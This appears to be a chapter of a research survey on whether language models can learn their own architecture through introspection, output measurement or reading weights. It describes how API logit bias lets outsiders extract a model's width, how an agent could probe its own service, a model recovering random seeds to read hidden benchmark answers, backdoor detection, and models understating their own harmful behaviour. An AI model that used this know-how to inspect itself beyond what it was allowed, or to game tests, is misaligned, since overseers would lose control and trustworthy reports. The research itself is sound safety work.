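Von Neumann believed that there was "a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative", meaning that a machine with fewer parts could only build machines less complex than itself. Machines above that minimum could build others as complex as themselves or more so. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI systems that improve themselves. They argue that a system needs introspection to cross it, which they define as the ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct faults.

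The program that Zhang and colleagues describe recovers its own text from a stored description, simulates that text for at most T steps, scores the result, and outputs a modified text, which runs next. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such programs exist, as long as the scoring and modifying procedures always finish. A program's access to its own text is not introspection in Lindsey's sense, which is awareness of passing internal states.

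They then set out to prove that a program needs this kind of built-in description to be able to make any chosen change to itself and keep that ability afterwards. The proof depends on the program working out each edit itself and receiving none of its own code from outside.

An AI system with permission to open its own files, like Fan and colleagues' model, would not meet the second condition. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system supplied with its code needs no built-in description, but they regard such a system as dependent on outside help. This exception matters more than the theorem for a developer deciding on file permissions.

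In another theorem, on completeness, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a program of their kind can eventually turn itself into any program. This is weaker than it looks, because in the proof the program tries stored texts in order until it reaches the target, without checking whether any of them is an improvement. Reaching a particular text of 100 bits, about a dozen letters, could take more than 10³⁰ steps.

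The argument also has a gap. Under the paper's definition, each program produces its successor using the modification rule it already has, but the proof introduces new rules chosen to reach the target. A program whose rule was "change nothing" would stay the same forever. The argument supports only the claim that every target can be reached with a suitable choice of rules.

They conclude from this theorem that no safety rule in a program's own code is guaranteed to survive, and that a lasting rule has to be enforced from outside, where the program can't change it. The gap makes this conclusion too strong mathematically, since a modification rule that never touches the safety rule would preserve it. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent likewise chooses not to change its goal. The conclusion is still sound engineering advice, because a developer can rarely be sure what a capable system's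 modification rule will do.

Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible rewrite of a program, whether the new version will perform well enough. Particular cases may still be easy, and a test that runs for a fixed time always gives an answer, though not always the right one. Schmidhuber had already argued that such results matter little to a machine that will face only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

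The threshold is still a conjecture, as Zhang and colleagues say. They have no measure of a language model's complexity and no experiment in which models above some level of introspection keep improving while models below it stall. The argument for applying the threshold to language models is mostly an analogy with von Neumann's machines, supported by studies in which self-improvement soon levelled off.

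Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons why present models may fall short. A model's weights are far too large to fit in its context window, and a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much of its own processing the model could simulate. A model can use many passes by writing out its reasoning, but they object that this works on the text and not on the weights. They also expect any description of the weights to be approximate, with errors that build up from one round to the next. This last point seems mistaken for a model that can open its files, because the weights are stored as a finite string of bits, which a program can copy without error.

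Fan and colleagues' experiment fits poorly with a strict reading of the conjecture, because their larger model made its edits without a complete simulation of its own network. The experiment doesn't refute the conjecture, though, because the model made only a limited set of edits and the conjecture is about improvement that continues indefinitely.

### Idealised reasoners and trained networks

The machines in Reinhardt's theorem are truthful and know every logical consequence of what they know. A language model meets neither condition, because it sometimes makes false statements and may answer a question differently when the user rewords it. The theorem does not rule out an untruthful machine that asserts both that it is program e and that it is always right.

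A real system also has limited time, so it could hold both beliefs without ever working through the argument that they conflict, although that argument takes only five steps. We can therefore infer little from the dichotomy about what a language model could come to believe about its own code, and less about what it could do with that code.

The results about what is possible carry over more easily. An agent that can write Python can write a quine, and it can write programs that analyse their own text. These programs contain descriptions of themselves, but not of the network that wrote them. To describe that network, the agent would need its weights, or training would have to have left a usable description of the network inside it. Kleene's theorem doesn't rule out training leaving such a description, but experiments are needed to determine whether this has happened in any particular model.

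## Experiments on whether language models can see their own workings

The easiest way to find out whether training has left a language model with a usable description of itself is to ask it, but a correct answer may only repeat what the model was trained on, as in Lindsey's example of the model that calls itself a transformer. A useful experiment has to show that the model learned something by examining itself that it couldn't have learned from an outside source. Wrong answers are often easier to interpret, because they show where the model gets its information.

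### Models that name the wrong maker

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested 27 language models and found that seven misidentified themselves. They also collected cases that users had already noticed. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI had developed it. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when people asked in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4 called itself GPT-3.

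Some users suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. Li and colleagues checked for such copying by comparing the models' outputs, and found that models that misidentified themselves produced quite different text from the models they named. They attribute the misidentification to training text, which is full of references to well-known models. Unless developers teach a model its own name through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), it may learn another model's name.

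Some models still misidentify their developer. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) did so, most often naming OpenAI, followed by DeepSeek and Anthropic. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial questions, models that got their maker wrong mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai and colleagues found that most models also failed to recognise their own writing and tended to credit texts to GPT or Claude.

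Models that reason before they answer seem to be better at identifying themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four of them correctly named their own model family in 314 of 320 trials, but never gave their exact model name. This is roughly what we would expect if their developers had taught them the family name and little more.

These errors show that models often take their identity from text. They are weaker evidence about introspection, because no part of a network's arithmetic identifies its maker, so even a model that could examine its own arithmetic might find nothing to report. A fairer test would be to ask a model about something that happens while it runs.

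### What an outsider could work out

A language model might be able to detect its own sampling temperature, a setting in the serving code that controls how randomly it picks tokens. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, and at a high temperature it picks lower-scoring tokens more often. In an earlier study, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then inferred from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. The researchers counted a correct answer as a simple form of introspection because the temperature had helped to cause the answer.

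Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) objected in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. The man can then say correctly whether he has a fever, but he hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that a system's method of learning about itself must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

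In one experiment, four models from OpenAI and Google wrote factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game) at many temperatures. The models nearly always said that their temperature was high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. Other models judged the temperature from the same sentences as well as the model that had written them, but none did better than guessing.

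Looking inward could hardly have helped the models. The serving code applies the temperature after the last layer has produced its scores, so the setting never enters the network. It shows only in which tokens are chosen, and an outsider can read those too. Other parts of a system's design may be just as undetectable from inside a forward pass.

A language model's network computes the probability that the model gives to a sentence. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald tested whether a model's answers to questions about language matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. Privileged access should make the match with its own probabilities closer, but they found no sign of this.

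*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports a related weakness in experiments that seemed to show models reading their own hidden states. In one experiment, researchers sorted short accounts of good and bad behaviour into two groups according to the hidden states each account produced in the model. They showed the model some accounts with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. It labelled them well, which looked like introspection.

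But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the input words, before any layer had processed them, and it did at least as well. In another version, they scrambled the labels that defined the groups, so that the groups still depended on the hidden states but no longer on the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label, so they had apparently been classifying the stories rather than their own hidden states.

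### Concept injection

To rule out clues in the text, researchers can change the hidden states and leave the text alone. Lindsey's method, concept injection, works like this:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its hidden state just before it answers.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remainder is a pattern that roughly stands for bread.
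3. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model processes the question and answers it, add the pattern to its hidden states at one layer.

The fourth step replaces a hidden state h with h + αv, where v is the pattern and α is the strength of the injection. The question is worded the same with or without an injection, so the model can answer reliably only if something from inside the network affects its answer.

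Lindsey tested nine Claude models, all of which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable ones. A model succeeded if it said that it detected a thought before it had written the concept's name, and then named the right concept. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when he injected the pattern at the best strength, about two thirds of the way through the layers. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to notice one.

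When Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, the model reported something to do with loudness or shouting, but most attempts failed. The model did not notice weak injections, and very strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

Lindsey also checked whether injections made the model more likely to say yes in general. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. The explanation in the prompt seems to matter a great deal, though. When he left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested that it had noticed the injection.

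In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place answer, "bread", as if the model had written it, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the hidden states before the answer, the model tended to accept the answer as its own. So it was apparently checking the answer against its earlier hidden states, not just against the conversation.

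In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that detect injected concepts, mainly in Google's open-weight model Gemma3-27B. They found two groups of features, which are recurring patterns in the hidden states. One group, in later layers, produces the answer "no" by default. The other, soon after the injection point, reacts to many kinds of unusual input from earlier layers and switches the first group off. Naming the injected concept depends mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers.

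The version of Gemma trained only to predict text lacked the ability. It claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. Macar and colleagues compared saved versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish every stage of its training, and found that the ability appeared during preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers.

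Tests like Lindsey's may also underestimate how well a model can detect its own internal states. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse some requests also teaches them to deny having such states. When they removed the pattern associated with refusal from Gemma's hidden states, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

It is hard to tell whether a model has noticed a thought about bread or is merely being pushed to say "bread". In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by using disturbances that have no meaning. They either added random numbers to the outputs of a model's layers or used dropout, which sets some of those outputs to zero at random and scales up the rest. They tested eight open-weight models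 with 8 to 36 billion weights.

Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models could tell which of two sentences the researchers had disturbed with about 80% accuracy or more, and most were always right. When shown a single undisturbed sentence, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths at which they could still answer simple questions, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9%.

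The models found it harder to tell the two disturbances apart. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B got steadily better at this as both disturbances became stronger. Qwen3-32B picked the right name for noise in up to 86.7% of trials when the options were "masking" and "jitter". Fornasiere and colleagues also tried 50 pairs of labels unrelated to the disturbances, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern.

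This is perhaps the closest any of these experiments comes to a model finding out about its own design. Some developers use dropout during training and turn it off afterwards, so a model that recognised dropout could tell that it was in training even if nothing in the text indicated this. But these models reacted to a disturbance while it was happening, without reading any training code, and according to their documentation their developers hadn't trained them with either kind of disturbance. Nobody has explained how the models connected the effect of dropout with the word.

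### Disputes over what the models detect

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, again without any false alarms. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer.

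Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses at the injected concept, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify it. The models name the concept correctly only when the injection pushes them to talk about it anyway.

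Lederman and Mahowald also found that injection makes models agree to strange claims. At one of the layers where detection seemed most convincing, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. They still think the detection at that layer is genuine, because Qwen said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself. At many other layers, though, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received one, which looks more like a general tendency to say yes.

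Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic but left its hidden states unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers added a separate answer option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama still did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models' apparent awareness of injections could be a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

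Even if the models passed this test, Singh and colleagues would not call it introspection, a word they reserve for systems that form representations of their own representations. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden states grew too large, and it would detect injections without representing them. This distinction matters for theories of the mind, but less for the question of access, because even such a rule could give people information they need. The more important limit is how little information it would give.

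In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined how hard it is to detect a disturbance inside a model. They disturbed OLMo 3 32B's processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. They also trained a probe to answer the same question. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states from outside.

| Stage of training | Probe's accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
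|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe could find the disturbed sentence long before the model could report it. Even in a network with random weights, it was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels. A disturbance leaves a trace just by passing through the layers, so a model can learn to report that trace without any wider ability to inspect itself. The result also depends heavily on where the disturbance enters. When Rubin and colleagues moved it from the bottom of the network to a slightly higher layer, the trained model's accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7%.

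Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no evidence that eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion weights could detect changes to their own workings. He altered one component at a time, asked the models whether their computation had changed, and collected more than 78,000 measurements. The models together scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe detected the same changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model specially trained to report such changes got all 200 of its test trials right.

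This seems to contradict Fornasiere and colleagues, whose models often made no errors. But they disturbed every layer for the length of a sentence, while Ferrara changed a single component, and most of their models were larger than his. Current models probably detect large disturbances and miss small ones, even when a probe can detect the small ones. Ferrara's trained model suggests that developers could close much of this gap deliberately, and perhaps also by accident.

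### Predicting one's own behaviour

Injections are artificial, and a model in normal use has more reason to know what it is likely to do. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first one's answers from examples. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which is evidence that it has privileged access to information about itself. Singh and colleagues point out, though, that the first model might do this by computing its answer during the forward pass without outputting it.

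In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage without this special training. They asked models to predict, for example, the fourth word of an answer before writing it, or the decision they would reach if they reasoned through an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models did. Naphade and colleagues distinguish this from "mechanistic introspection", in which a model would report on its weights or hidden states. They did not test that ability, and expected it to be very limited even in large models.

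In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied a model's reports about something it had learned in training. They trained a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with random preferences over five attributes. For instance, "Gregor Samsa" might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. The training data contained only choices and never stated the preferences.

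Partway through training, the model's choices matched the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Its descriptions of the preferences matched its choices much less well, at 0.25. After three times as much training, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything. The researchers asked for the descriptions in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't have worked them out from its earlier choices.

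This is probably the best evidence that a model can describe something it holds only in its weights. Atkinson and colleagues also found that the components used for choosing and for describing overlapped more in accurate models than in inaccurate ones. But the result concerns five numbers per character that the model had practised using thousands of times. An outsider could also calculate these numbers from the model's choices, as the researchers did.

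Models' self-reports are a poor guide to the behaviour that developers most want to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with what they did in nine evaluations. The topics included demographic bias, giving in to users, gaming a scoring rule, lying under pressure and breaking rules while acting as agents. The twelve entries were six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), with each frontier model tested both with and without reasoning.

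In their evaluation of whether models give in to users, Blandfort and Pawar first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, which was wrong and didn't show where it gave in most often. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across models and evaluations.

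| Who made the prediction | What the predictor saw | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model acting as analyst | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
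| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Nobody (the other models' average behaviour) | Nothing from the model under test | 0.53 |

When the models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Giving them the exact questions helped, but a model did about as well when it answered for capable AI agents in general (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error). Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did. A model's predictions matched its own behaviour barely better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25).

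Similarity between the models could partly explain these results. On the evaluation of general ability, models tend to find the same subjects hard, so there is little individual to know about each one. But on some of the agent evaluations, almost all the reliable variation was specific to the model.

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models working from a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

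Larger models were not noticeably better at predicting their own behaviour, though the results are uncertain enough that a small improvement is possible. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before fine-tuning.

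There was one small sign that the models might have knowledge specific to themselves. When they saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves added a little to what could be predicted from the average behaviour of other models. But this might just come from reading the questions carefully.

These results are much worse than those on predicting a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is because a single answer forms during the forward pass that produces it, so a model can learn to report on it early. How often the model gives in to users across a thousand conversations is a consequence of its weights, but no single forward pass computes that rate. Atkinson and colleagues' result suggests that heavy training can sometimes enable a model to report a lasting disposition, at least when it is as simple as five numbers.

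### The missing test of layers, size and chips

All of these studies tested either temporary states, such as an injected pattern or a burst of noise, or habits, such as a preference or how often the model gives in. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model can discover by introspection how many layers or weights it has, or what type of chip it runs on.

The closest work seems to be *Another Blueprint In The Wall* (2026), which repeatedly prompted models to describe their own architecture. The models gave detailed, stable accounts that looked highly credible, but the source of the information was much less certain than their confident tone implied. Stability is weak evidence that a model has observed its own workings, since it can repeat a fact from its training text, or a mistake, just as consistently.

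A proper test could use controls from the experiments above. Researchers might train several models with different numbers of layers on the same text, with every mention of the models' own design removed, and then ask each model how many layers it has. If the answers followed the true numbers, and models answered more accurately about themselves than about each other, the result would be hard to explain as recitation of training text.

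Language models may well be unable to report how many layers they have, since they can predict the next word without counting them. The type of chip might leave a trace, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently. But Fornasiere and colleagues found that each model failed to detect noise below a certain strength, and rounding differences are probably far weaker than that. On the other hand, Rubin and colleagues showed with random networks that hidden states can carry information without being trained to.

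Fornasiere and colleagues suggest trying quantisation next. Quantisation stores a network's numbers at lower precision to save memory. An operator chooses the precision when setting up the system, so a model that could detect it would have information about its own design.

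## Experiments on working out a network's design from its outputs or weights

A model that can't discover its own dimensions by introspection might still be able to measure them as an outsider would. In 2024, outsiders measured the width of several of OpenAI's models by sending ordinary paid requests to the company's servers. A network's width is how many numbers its hidden state contains for each token.

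This is consistent with Moore's finding that a sealed machine's outputs don't determine its design, because the researchers already knew that almost every language model computes its token scores from the final hidden state with one fixed table of weights. That step leaves a pattern in the scores that depends on the model's width.

### Measuring width from output scores

Suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of only four tokens. Its last table of weights makes the score for "cat" equal to the first number in the hidden state, the score for "dog" equal to the second, the score for "bird" equal to their sum, and the score for "fish" equal to twice the first minus the second.

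| Prompt | Hidden state | cat | dog | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An observer sees the scores but not the hidden states. The scores for prompt C are twice those for A minus those for B (for "fish", 2 × 5 − 0 = 10). However many more prompts the observer tried, each list of scores would be a combination of the lists for A and B, because only two numbers in the hidden state vary. The lists for A and B are not multiples of each other, so the width is two rather than one.

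The same reasoning works for any model whose scores z come from

z = Wh

where h is the final hidden state and W is the last table of weights. If h contains d numbers, no more than d lists of scores can be independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. Qwen3.5-27B gives about 248,000 scores at a time, but after 5,120 independent lists every new one would be a mixture of earlier ones.

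Computers round their numbers, so real lists are never exact mixtures. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore calculated how much each further dimension contributes to the lists and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For OpenAI's older GPT-2 Small it came at 757, although the published width is 768. Carlini and colleagues checked and found that the model uses only 757 dimensions, a fact its configuration file doesn't mention.

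Commercial services didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's gave the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a setting called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of four tokens at a time until all four appeared in the top five with the token that was normally most likely. They compared the four with that token, subtracted the bias they had added, and repeated the process with the next four.

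| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

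Width is a useful clue to a model's total size, but the method reveals little else about the design. It can't recover the last table exactly, because many pairs of tables and hidden states produce the same scores. Carlini and colleagues also saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, which do more than multiply by a table.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive. One suggested defence, forbidding customers to adjust scores and see probabilities in the same request, makes the method about ten times as expensive. Hiding the probabilities altogether doesn't stop it, because a customer who can still adjust scores can raise a token's score until it passes that of the most likely token. The best version of this needed about 3.7 requests per score. All of these methods require logit bias, though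 Carlini and colleagues thought other settings, such as temperature, might leak the same information.

The settings a service offers now determine how much an outsider can learn about its model. A service that returned full lists of scores would still reveal the model's width, and Finlayson and colleagues could tell from a single full list which model had produced it. A provider can also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding weights too small to noticeably affect its predictions and feeding them random numbers. A model that measured itself through such a service would get the wrong width and probably not notice.

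A chatbot can't take this measurement during a conversation, because it receives the tokens that the serving code picked but not their scores. An agent could take it if it could send requests to its own service and get probabilities back. With four scores per request, measuring a network as wide as Qwen3.5-27B would take about 6.5 million requests, which its operator might well notice. An agent that shares a server with its network may have a quicker way, since Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier attack in which an intruder on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all the model's hidden layers.

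### Reading small networks

An agent that can open its own weight files doesn't need to measure its network's width, because the files list the dimensions of every table of weights. It would still have to use the numbers to work out what the tables do.

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a general-purpose language model could work out from a small network's weights what the network had learned to do. The MIT researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a network's 17,253 weights as plain text and asked which game the network had learned to play. With no access to tools, Astra identified the game with 99% confidence as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. It also recognised three other games, and the shapes that three small image generators had learned to draw.

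Takehi and colleagues use the term "weight-space programming" for reading and writing weights directly. Astra could also write weights. In a single reply, it produced a network that scored 517 points at Breakout, compared with 25 for one the researchers had trained by trial and error for 500 million steps.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day replication the day after the MIT post appeared. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they showed the four game networks to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, three times each. Each model named the right game in all 12 attempts. When they shuffled the weights within each table, both models' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the numbers, so the models had been relying on the arrangement and not guessing from the size of the network or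 the wording of the question.

Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The comparison with training probably overstates Astra's relative performance, because other researchers have scored about 679 on the same game with a better-tuned version of the same training method.

The prompt makes the weights much easier to interpret. The games take place on a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt states which inputs stand for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, so each weight in the first layer can be matched to a kind of object and a square. If an object never enters a square, there is no reason for training to change the weights for that object there, and they stay small. The large weights therefore show roughly where each kind of object goes.

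In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) drew these maps with three lines of Python. Breakout's paddle shows up as a line along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is easy to recognise. He argues that a good human researcher could do everything Astra did. That seems fair for this task, although Astra had to find the pattern in a list of numbers without drawing anything.

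To see whether Astra could read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the MIT experiment hadn't used. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player hits them by standing still. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. In an earlier version of the network, trained for less time and using only six holes, Astra found exactly those six. But it misidentified the way to score as stepping on moles to collect them, and standing still as an action the player avoids.

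Astra mostly learned where things were but not what the actions did. In a game where an asteroid dodges bullets from a spaceship, it never inferred that the ship was firing them. It did better in one of three attempts at a shooting game, when it inferred that "up" and "down" must fire shots because the player never left the middle row.

### Guessing from familiar examples

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) removed most of the labels. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave them to Opus 5.5 as text, again without tools. The model recognised, with 90% and 92% confidence, two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

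Ahmed then reordered one network's outputs so that the vehicles had the positions animals normally have, which doesn't affect how well the network works. Opus 5.5 correctly found which four outputs belonged together, but it still named them according to the usual order. It mistook "automobile" and "truck" for "deer" and "horse", and its interpretations of nine pairs were all wrong.

Opus 5.5 did no better with a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It was 70% confident that the network classified animal photographs, and it read the output for trees as "frog". It had correctly noticed a feature that responded to green and favoured that output. Ahmed concludes that Opus 5.5 does accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers and fills in the meaning from data sets it remembers. He ran most conditions only once, and few people or AI systems could trace 125,000 weights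 by hand, so the results describe what one model did without tools and don't establish a permanent limit.

If the same bias affected a model reading its own weights, the model would tend to describe the standard design and make its worst mistakes where its developer had done something unusual.

Opus 5.5 was better at working out how a network had been trained. Training of one of Ahmed's networks had stopped after three updates, and Opus 5.5 estimated that there had been about three. It based this on the running averages stored in the file and the usual settings of PyTorch, a common software library for training networks. A file of weights can therefore reveal something about the training code, even if the code is on another machine.

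*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) describes a benchmark in which training had left a few weights at their random starting values in early versions of some tasks. Astra tried 25 times to work backwards from these weights to the seed, the number that determines the whole random sequence, and succeeded 15 times. In one case it regenerated the original weights and read off the hidden answers. The researchers excluded these results and rebuilt the tasks.

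In another task, Astra reconstructed how colours tended to vary together in a network's training photographs, using 96 variances stored in one of the network's layers. Neither method would apply directly to most large language models, because training normally updates nearly all their weights and their layers don't usually store such statistics.

### Written networks and trained ones

The networks that Astra writes are much easier to understand than trained networks. In one of its Breakout networks, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. Some units track the ball, others predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 and Astra to translate this network into ordinary Python without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations the researchers tested.

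*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes such networks as programs in network form. In 21 released models that language models had written for language tasks, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, whereas training a game-playing network leaves nearly every weight nonzero. Some tasks, such as recognising handwriting, may have no short program to find. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that reads handwritten digits, the results averaged about 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for matching each image to the average picture of each digit.

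Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested the difference on a larger scale. They gave Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, changing or analysing small networks. It could write programs to examine the weights and could run a network up to 50 times, but it couldn't train anything. Astra solved 83% of the problems, including all 478 that used weights written by a program. In one type of problem, the network contained six counters, and Astra had to work out when its outputs would repeat, which could take more than 10¹³ steps. Astra solved all 20 of these problems without running the network. It read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and used a theorem about remainders to combine them.

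Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved trained networks, and 228 depended on how a network would behave on real data that Astra couldn't see. In one kind of problem, Astra had to decide which of ten proposed repairs would restore a damaged classifier's accuracy, which required understanding the network and not just reading it. When the proposals came within six percentage points of the threshold, Astra got 2 of 27 right.

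Astra's weaknesses may not persist in later models. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani chose 30 problems from tasks on which Astra had done worst and gave them to other models. Astra had solved 13 of the 30, and its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 29. On the 15 problems that involved unseen photographs, Astra had solved 1, Astra 6.2 solved 14, and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 8, with three open-weight models far behind.

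### Looking for a hidden fault

Goworek and colleagues also tried the task of detecting whether someone had tampered with a network, which might matter more than games to a system studying itself. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights each. One model in each pair had learned from poisoned text to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could open the weights as text but couldn't run any code.

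When the poisoned text had been mixed in throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all 10 attempts. Random guessing would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing that. When the poisoned text appeared only in extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 attempts, and guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

Astra never found the keyword or described what the poison did. In all 10 successful attempts, its evidence was that a few tokens that hardly ever occur in normal text had weights that looked trained in the poisoned model and untouched in the clean one. Astra thought these tokens were the trigger, but they were probably part of the gibberish. As in the games, it was reading the input layer, where each row of weights belongs to a known token.

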